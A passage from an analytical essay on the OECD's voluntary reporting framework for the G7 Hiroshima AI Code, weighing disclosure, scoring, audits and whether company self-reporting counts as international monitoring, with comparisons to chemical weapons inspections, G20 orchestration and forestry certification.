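The most encouraging figure comes from climate reporting. From 2013, Britain required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues (2021) compared these companies, before and after the change, with similar European ones that had no such requirement. *Unmitigated* reports their finding that the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others.

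A voluntary scheme is unlikely to have a similar effect. The British law also applied to companies that would never have volunteered, and these may have had the most room to improve. Companies that volunteer are more likely to be proud of their record already. British companies also had to keep reporting when their figures looked bad, whereas a company can leave the OECD's register by not filing again.

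The effect of reporting also depends on the kind of information reported. Companies report emissions in tonnes, so a shareholder can compare a company with its rivals and with its own performance the year before. Most answers to the OECD's questionnaire are ticked boxes and written descriptions, so readers could not easily tell whether a company was improving. Even a legal duty to complete the questionnaire might therefore have less effect than the British rule.

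Climate reporting supports the hope that voluntary disclosure can help more indirectly, by preparing for later regulation. *Unmitigated* describes how companies first disclosed climate risks voluntarily and inconsistently. Researchers measured what the companies published, a task force recommended a common format in 2017, and regulators later built on it. The Hiroshima framework could similarly give companies and regulators a shared vocabulary for a later law. Most of the benefit would then come from the law, which would also require companies outside the register to change.

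Voluntary reporting can also decline before any law requires it. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened among internet companies, which around 2010 began publishing figures on government requests for user data and content removal. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and more than 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. By 2021 the total had reached 88. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms then fell steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency site.

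The EU's Digital Services Act has forced large platforms to publish specific figures. X had to disclose that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English but no more than two for Polish, Dutch or Italian. In a voluntary report, X could have truthfully described its moderation as "multilingual" without giving these figures.

### The dispute over scoring

At the Tokyo meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed the companies a set of criteria for judging reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. Companies argued that a ranking would ignore differences between business models. A telecoms operator that adapts someone else's model does have less to report about training data than OpenAI. Some also worried that low scores would discourage companies from taking part at all.

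Ema and colleagues largely came to share this view. They warned auditors, rating agencies and journalists about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. If a score counted how many kinds of test a company mentions, companies would mention more tests. The researchers preferred to give companies credit for openness when they publish a report, and to judge the report's quality in light of the company's industry and culture.

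Experience with internet companies gives some support to the other side. According to Bommasani and colleagues, civil society groups began ranking platforms to pressure them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, scored companies on how they protected users, and high scorers such as Apple and WordPress advertised their results. A busy customer can act on a ranking but not on 60 pages of text.

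The effect of ranking companies also depends on what the score measures. Bommasani and colleagues had helped create an index that scores AI developers on what they disclose, using 100 indicators. The ten developers it covered in 2023 averaged 37 points. A company that admits to lacking a safeguard can earn the same point on such an index as one that describes a good safeguard. Scoring disclosure therefore answers the companies' best objection, that ranking would punish candour, but it does not solve Goodhart's problem.

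Companies accept comparison in principle. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) welcomes a common format because it can make measures against risk easier to compare, but stresses that reporting is voluntary and at each organisation's discretion. However, any reports that can be compared will also let readers judge which companies are doing worse than others.

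### Standard answers

Version 2.0 uses tick boxes, which has largely settled the argument about standard answers, and these make reports easier to compare. Some Tokyo interviewees had liked the vagueness of the first questionnaire because its loose definition of "advanced AI systems" let companies that work with small or open-weight models take part. The OECD has kept that breadth in the new form.

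The new format also makes it easier to rank companies, because a journalist or consultant can now count each company's ticks and publish a table. Such a ranking would be unreliable. Nobody checks the ticks, so a company that ticked boxes generously would place above one that ticked only what it could prove. The OECD could reduce this risk by publishing a better comparison of its own, for example of how fully each company explained the boxes it ticked.

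### Outside audits

An audit would provide evidence that a report is true, which neither scores nor standard answers can do. Kolt and colleagues argue that reporting pushes careless developers to invest in safety partly because outsiders can verify what they say. Without verification, a careless developer can copy a careful one's answers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices.

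Companies are understandably wary of audits, because an auditor would need access to systems and documents that they keep secret from competitors and sometimes from customers. For the 40-person company in Osaka, even a small audit would cost far more than spending an afternoon on the OECD's form. If the OECD made audits compulsory, many small firms would probably leave, and the companies that stayed would be those that least needed checking.

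Ema and colleagues suggest handling audits through schemes separate from the framework. Their July 2025 presentation also divides the work of keeping reports truthful. Expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes would help companies write accurately, authorities and courts would act against deceptive claims, and journalists, academics, civil society and the market would detect false ones. The last role is the least convincing, because outsiders can usually spot a false claim only after something has gone wrong or an employee has talked.

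Version 2.0 does not resolve this dispute, because the OECD still relies on companies' own attestations. As a compromise, companies could be allowed to have a few important claims tested and say so in their reports, much as Bogen and colleagues recommend. The hotel could then see from the reports that an auditor had watched only one of the two suppliers stop a refund, even though both had ticked "human approval".

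## Firms in place of states: whether the categories of monitoring still hold

An auditor's signature would give readers more reason to trust a report, but it would still leave out governments, which most accounts of international monitoring take for granted. The IAEA, ICAO and the FATF, the usual examples of monitoring bodies, all deal mainly with states. The OECD deals with companies under the framework, and Japan has no part in what the company in Osaka writes. This suggests a challenge to the typologies themselves:

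1. Typologies treat monitoring as a relation between an international body and states.
2. Under the framework, companies report on themselves and no state answers for them.
3. The framework therefore falls outside the category of monitoring.
4. The framework is nevertheless a way of monitoring.
5. The category is therefore too narrow.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, but the argument needs it, because some things that fall outside the category of monitoring, such as a telephone directory, give no reason to widen it.

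The G7 and the OECD both describe the framework as monitoring, and so accept that the term can apply to companies. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025), an entry in a database of digital policies, also uses the term. But the label is weak evidence that the framework monitors companies, since an organisation can call its work monitoring without comparing anyone's conduct with anything.

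### Do the typologies require states?

One reply is that the categories describe what monitoring does, regardless of who reports. An accountant is auditing whether the books belong to a city or a shop.

Ho and colleagues can be read this way, because they define monitoring by what the monitor does, such as auditing or issuing licences, and do not specify whom it monitors. They suggest that their proposed governance organisation could monitor compliance "either independently or in association with industry groups". That phrase is weak support, because it does not specify whether the industry groups would help to monitor governments or companies. An industry association that checks its members is also quite different from a company that reports on itself. Their discussion of self-reporting gives better support. It mentions proposals for registering training runs, the large computing jobs that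 produce new models, and developers would presumably have to supply that information.

Their reasons for wanting monitoring are about states, though. They think it may be necessary where "states have incentives to undercut each other's regulatory commitments", and most of their precedents are bodies that check jurisdictions. The Institute for Law & AI's review has a similar split, with definitions about states and some examples about companies.

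The first premise is therefore true of the typologies' examples and motives but not of all their definitions. The third step fails as a result, since having companies file the reports does not by itself put the framework outside the category. Its place in the category depends on whether anyone performs the monitoring function.

### How the chemical weapons treaty reaches companies

For decades, international monitoring has also reached companies through their governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but many of the substances used to make them have ordinary industrial uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore needs to know what private factories are doing.

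A national authority within DESNZ, the British energy ministry, oversees British plants that work with certain chemicals, and Britain sends the OPCW detailed declarations on these plants every year. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the sites to check the declarations "first hand", according to DESNZ guidance. Most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection.

The reporting chain depends on national law. The OPCW's checklist for legislators calls for "mandatory reporting by natural and legal persons" to the national authority. India's authority must check declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, according to the stated reasons for the country's law, reproduced in the legal database Indian Kanoon. In the United States, the government can require companies to file declarations and admit inspectors, and the Department of Commerce can obtain warrants, according to vLex's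 *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The Trench's *The OPCW and the industry* describes how a national authority also helps companies fill in the forms and deliver them on time.

The second premise is true. Britain has to answer for a British plant that conceals a substance, because the concealment makes Britain's own declaration wrong. Japan, however, breaks no promise if the Osaka company conceals a failure in its report to the OECD. Under the framework, the state matters only for eligibility, because a company must be based in an eligible jurisdiction.

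The Convention differs from the framework in at least three ways: a state answers for the information, companies have to provide it, and somebody checks it. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the state's responsibility alone turns reporting into monitoring. Two imaginary cases help to separate the three differences.

The concept of monitoring depends more on checking conduct than on a state's involvement. Suppose Japan signed every Japanese company's report and forwarded it to the OECD, which published it unread. A state would now answer for the report, but nobody would have compared the company's conduct with the Code. Suppose instead that the OECD, with the company's consent, sent two engineers to Osaka to see whether a person really approves large refunds before the booking agent pays them. Most people would call that visit monitoring, even though no state took part.

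States still matter in practice. The two engineers could enter only with a company's permission, whereas the Department of Commerce can get a warrant. An international body that wants to check unwilling companies needs a government's backing. That probably explains why so many precedents involve states, even though the definition of monitoring doesn't require them.

The comparison with chemicals has limits. The Convention's inspectors deal with listed substances, often in amounts above a set threshold. Much of the Code calls for "appropriate" measures, or uses a similar term, so an inspector in Osaka would have to judge whether the refund control was good enough as well as whether it existed. Deciding which AI systems warrant international oversight is also harder than drawing up a list of chemicals because, as Ho and colleagues point out, billions of people already use AI and last year's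 most advanced models may be widely available today.

### Are unassessed reports monitoring at all?

The argument is weakest at its fourth step. Under a strict definition, a monitor compares conduct with a norm, but the OECD collects reports without assessing them against the Code. By that definition, it would be more accurate to call the framework information-sharing.

A defender could reply that a monitor may leave the comparing to others. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (2015), Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl borrow a distinction between "police patrols", in which those in charge look for misconduct themselves, and "fire alarms", in which they rely on third parties to report it. The OECD does not patrol, but anyone can read a company's report, and a former employee or an angry customer may know that an answer is false. If that person came forward,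 the OECD could remove the company from the listing.

Fire-alarm monitoring only works if someone responds to the alarm, and the OECD has not published a procedure for tip-offs. Someone who discovered a false answer could publish the evidence and hope that the secretariat noticed. That person would be monitoring the company with the framework's help, but it would be hard to credit the OECD with the monitoring.

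The argument that the category is too narrow also fails under the looser definition, which counts self-reporting as the mildest form of monitoring. Under that definition the framework fits the category, or very nearly does. If monitoring requires a check, the framework does not qualify, but this has nothing to do with companies, since a government report that nobody read would not qualify either.

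The conclusion would follow only from a definition that required little checking but applied only to states. The later discussion by Ho and colleagues comes closest, because its example of self-reporting is a climate treaty between states. Even there, the problem is the choice of examples, which would be easy to correct.

### Is it orchestration?

Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl's *Orchestration* (2015) offers another way to classify the framework. It distinguishes four ways of governing by whether the governor acts directly on its targets (those it wants to influence) and whether it has hard control or has to rely on persuasion and support.

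| | Hard control | Soft influence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hierarchy | Collaboration |
| Through a third party | Delegation | Orchestration |

In orchestration, an international organisation pursues its own goal by enlisting an intermediary, which is free to refuse. The organisation supports the intermediary with ideas, endorsement or resources, and the intermediary then acts on the targets. The theory was meant to explain how organisations with little authority or money can have any effect, according to *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), the closing chapter of the same book.

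If the OECD is the governor, the framework does not fit, because the secretariat deals directly with the companies whose conduct the Code addresses, without an intermediary. The right term for this is collaboration. The companies cannot be the intermediaries, because each reports on itself and is not asked to influence anyone else.

Orchestration fits much better with the G7 as the orchestrator, the OECD as the intermediary and the companies as the targets. Hagebölling (2021) argues in *Concert Governance* that informal groups such as the G7 and the G20 regularly govern by orchestrating other international institutions. The closest parallel is the G20's regulation of finance, which Viola (2015) studies in *Orchestration by design*. The G20 has no secretariat or binding powers, so it "calls upon" bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Viola names the OECD among its main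 intermediaries. The G7 Italian Presidency likewise "called on" the OECD to find ways of monitoring the Code.

Each part of the definition then has a match. The G7's goal is to get developers to apply the Code. It has given the OECD's work political endorsement and publicity, though how much money it has provided is less clear. The OECD collects the companies' reports. The G7 also lacks formal control of the OECD, because its members are a minority there. They still have considerable influence, and Viola notes the same complication with the G20, some of whose members help govern the IMF in another capacity.

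The theory also includes six conditions that make orchestration more likely. Viola tested all six on the G20, and the table shows the same test for the framework.

| Condition favouring orchestration | The G20 in finance, according to Viola | The G7 and the framework |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator cannot do the work itself | Met: no staff or resources of its own | Met: the presidency changes every year, and OECD staff run the register |
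| Suitable intermediaries exist | Met: so many that they needed a coordinator | Met: the OECD had a secretariat and its own AI Principles |
| The orchestrator is a focal point in its field | Met: its leaders made it the "premier forum" for economic cooperation in 2009 | Partly met: the G7 wrote the Code, but the UN and the EU are also centres of AI governance |
| Its staff have an open and creative culture | Hard to apply to a group without staff, though informality made it flexible | Hard to apply, for the same reason |
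| Its members' goals diverge | Met: they agreed on the need for some rules but not on how strict | Probably met: in 2023 the EU was negotiating a binding AI Act, and no other member had a comparable law |
| Its members leave it free to act | Not met: the members control it completely | Not met: G7 officials oversaw the drafting |

The framework clearly meets only the first two of the six conditions, though its failure to meet the last matters less than it seems. Viola argues that close control can encourage orchestration when a group is weak and its members disagree. Governments can then steer policy through a body they control, without handing power to a stronger one. This reasoning applies quite well to the G7. But the conditions only predict where orchestration is likely, so the case for calling the framework orchestration depends on the term's definition.

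In Viola's terms, international bodies usually "manage" states, by getting them to adopt and apply rules, but sometimes "bypass" them and address private companies directly. Securities regulators, for instance, wrote a code of conduct for credit-rating agencies and addressed it to both national authorities and the agencies. International codes for companies therefore existed before the G7 wrote its own.

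Calling the framework orchestration explains how the G7 gets the work done, but it does not settle whether the work is monitoring. An intermediary can monitor, as the IMF did after the G20 asked it in 2009 to help members assess one another's economic policies. IMF staff looked for inconsistencies, developed benchmarks and recommended corrections, and in 2011 they reported on seven countries whose imbalances exceeded the benchmarks. The IMF had been free to "accept or decline" the request, so a soft relationship between the G7 and the OECD does not by itself explain why the OECD leaves reports unassessed.

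Abbott and colleagues suggest one explanation. Governors who delegate worry that a capable agent will be unwilling to do the job, while orchestrators more often have a willing intermediary that lacks the means. The OECD's analysts can compare reports, but the OECD has no access to companies' systems and no power to demand it. An orchestrator can strengthen a weak intermediary, as the G20 did when it turned a thinly staffed forum on financial stability into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a stronger mandate. The G7 has done nothing similar for the OECD's work on the Code.

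Viola warns that orchestration can let states look active while avoiding harder regulation. Abbott and colleagues, however, expect governors to insist on hard control once a goal becomes important enough to them. The EU's enforcement powers over AI developers are consistent with that expectation.

### Four ways to change the framework

The competing definitions are easier to tell apart when applied to hypothetical versions of the framework. The table starts with the present version and changes one feature at a time.

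| Version | Does anyone audit, evaluate or certify? | Does anyone have the job of comparing conduct with the Code? | Does a state answer for the company? | Mode of governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present version | No | No | No | Orchestration by the G7 |
| The OECD checks substance | Yes, if it evaluates evidence | Yes | No | Orchestration by the G7 |
| Home states make filing compulsory | No | No | Only if states promise each other to enforce filing | Hierarchy within each country |
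| Governments review their companies' reports together | Yes, in a mild form | Yes | Yes | Collaboration among states |
| An accredited auditor signs each report | Yes | Only if the auditor tests for that | No | Delegation or orchestration, depending on who controls the auditor |

The least disruptive way to move the framework into monitoring would be for the OECD to check companies' answers. If its staff used their existing right to request unpublished information to test a few answers from each company against the Code, they would be monitoring companies directly, with no state in between. But a desk review could not show that a control works in daily use. The main obstacle is that the OECD would have to give up its rule against assessing the substance of answers.

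Compulsory filing would change the register more than any other reform, but it would do the least to change how the regime is classified. Meta could no longer stay out if American law required it to file. But companies could still answer vaguely, and if nobody read the answers critically, the regime would amount to compulsory information-sharing. For it to resemble the chemical weapons treaty, governments would also have to promise one another that their companies' reports were complete, and accept inspection.

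Adding joint review by governments would satisfy someone who thinks monitoring requires states. Japan would present the reports of Japanese companies, and officials from Canada or Germany would ask why one of them had left a question blank. The OECD already runs similar peer reviews for aid and bribery. Joint review would also give each government a reason to defend its own companies, particularly the large ones.

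Whether auditors monitor compliance depends on what they certify. An auditor who certified only that a report is accurate would verify the report without establishing whether the company follows the Code, so a company that truthfully reported having no control over its AI agents would pass. An auditor who certified that the company carries out the 11 actions would be monitoring compliance in the strict sense that Ho and colleagues use, but would first need a much more precise Code.

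The auditors would also be the third party missing between the OECD and the companies. The OECD would be delegating to them if it accredited them and could withdraw the accreditation, and orchestrating them if it only encouraged independent auditors and publicised their work. In practice the two overlap, as Abbott and colleagues acknowledge, because a threat to withdraw accreditation has little force if nobody else can do the job.

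### Four questions a typology should ask

The single category of "monitoring" hides differences between these versions. A typology could show them by asking, for any arrangement, who commits to the norm, who reports, who checks, and who responds when something is wrong. The table applies these four questions to the framework, the chemical weapons treaty, the G20's assessment of economic policies, and non-governmental certification schemes, such as those for sustainable forestry.

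| Arrangement | Who commits | Who reports | Who checks | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting framework | Companies that want a place in the listing | Organisations that choose to | Nobody, beyond formalities | The OECD, which may remove a company from the listing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States | Companies to their governments, and governments to the OPCW | National authorities and OPCW inspectors | Governments deal with companies, and the treaty's members with governments |
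| G20 policy assessment | G20 governments | G20 governments | IMF staff | G20 governments, on IMF advice |
| Non-governmental certification | Companies | Companies | Independent auditors | The certifier, which can withhold the certificate |

The last row is the most useful for the argument about states and firms. Companies make the commitments and do the reporting, as they do under the framework. These schemes differ from the framework in the column on checking because, as Abbott and colleagues note, they leave verification to independent auditors. Companies can therefore be monitored without a state in the chain, and the practice is already familiar.

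It also helps to separate commitment from reporting, because an organisation can file a report with the OECD without committing to the Code, although it is then left out of the listing. Its report describes its practices beside a norm it has never accepted, so it would be odd to accuse it of non-compliance. In the G20 case, by contrast, the same governments agree on the objectives, supply the information and decide what to do about the results.

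The question about checking should specify whether the checker tests that a report is true, that the conduct meets the norm, or both. Chemical weapons inspectors do much of both, since an undeclared substance may also be evidence of a banned activity. For AI, a report can be entirely true while the conduct it describes fails to meet the norm, as when a company with no safeguards says so.

If each of the four questions had only four possible answers (companies, states, an outside body or nobody), there would be 256 combinations, which is too many for a useful typology. The four-model scheme from Ho and colleagues is popular partly because readers can remember it. The questions would work better as a description attached to the existing category. An institution could count as monitoring if someone checks conduct against a norm, and the other three answers would then describe what kind of monitoring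 it is.

### What one case can show

If a typology held that only states can be monitored, one clear example of a monitored company would disprove it. Forestry certification is a better example than the framework, because nobody disputes that forestry auditors check something.

Ho and colleagues call their list of functions "non-exhaustive" and their four institutions "idealized", and they expected that real bodies might divide the work differently, so the framework's poor fit is much weaker evidence against their typology. One case also cannot show how common an arrangement is or whether it deserves its own category. If the framework remained the only one of its kind, the typology would need only a footnote to account for it.

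A case can still show where a typology treats different things as the same. Viola used the G20 in this way to examine the theory of orchestration. Five of the theory's six conditions held or hardly applied, but the sixth predicted the opposite of what happened, and Viola proposed a more complicated version for others to test. The G7's close oversight of the OECD's drafting fits the revised version. This is weak confirmation, though, because the G7 created the G20 and all seven G7 countries belong to it.

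The framework also suggests that international bodies dealing directly with companies may tend to leave reports unchecked, because no government compels the companies to take part and they can leave if the questions become uncomfortable. The UN Global Compact in its first decade and the OECD's scheme for online platforms seem to fit this pattern. Forestry certification does not, probably because some buyers want certified timber, so producers accept audits. If so, a determined customer can sometimes take the place of a state, and the equivalent in AI would be a large buyer that refuses to sign a contract until someone has checked the supplier's report.
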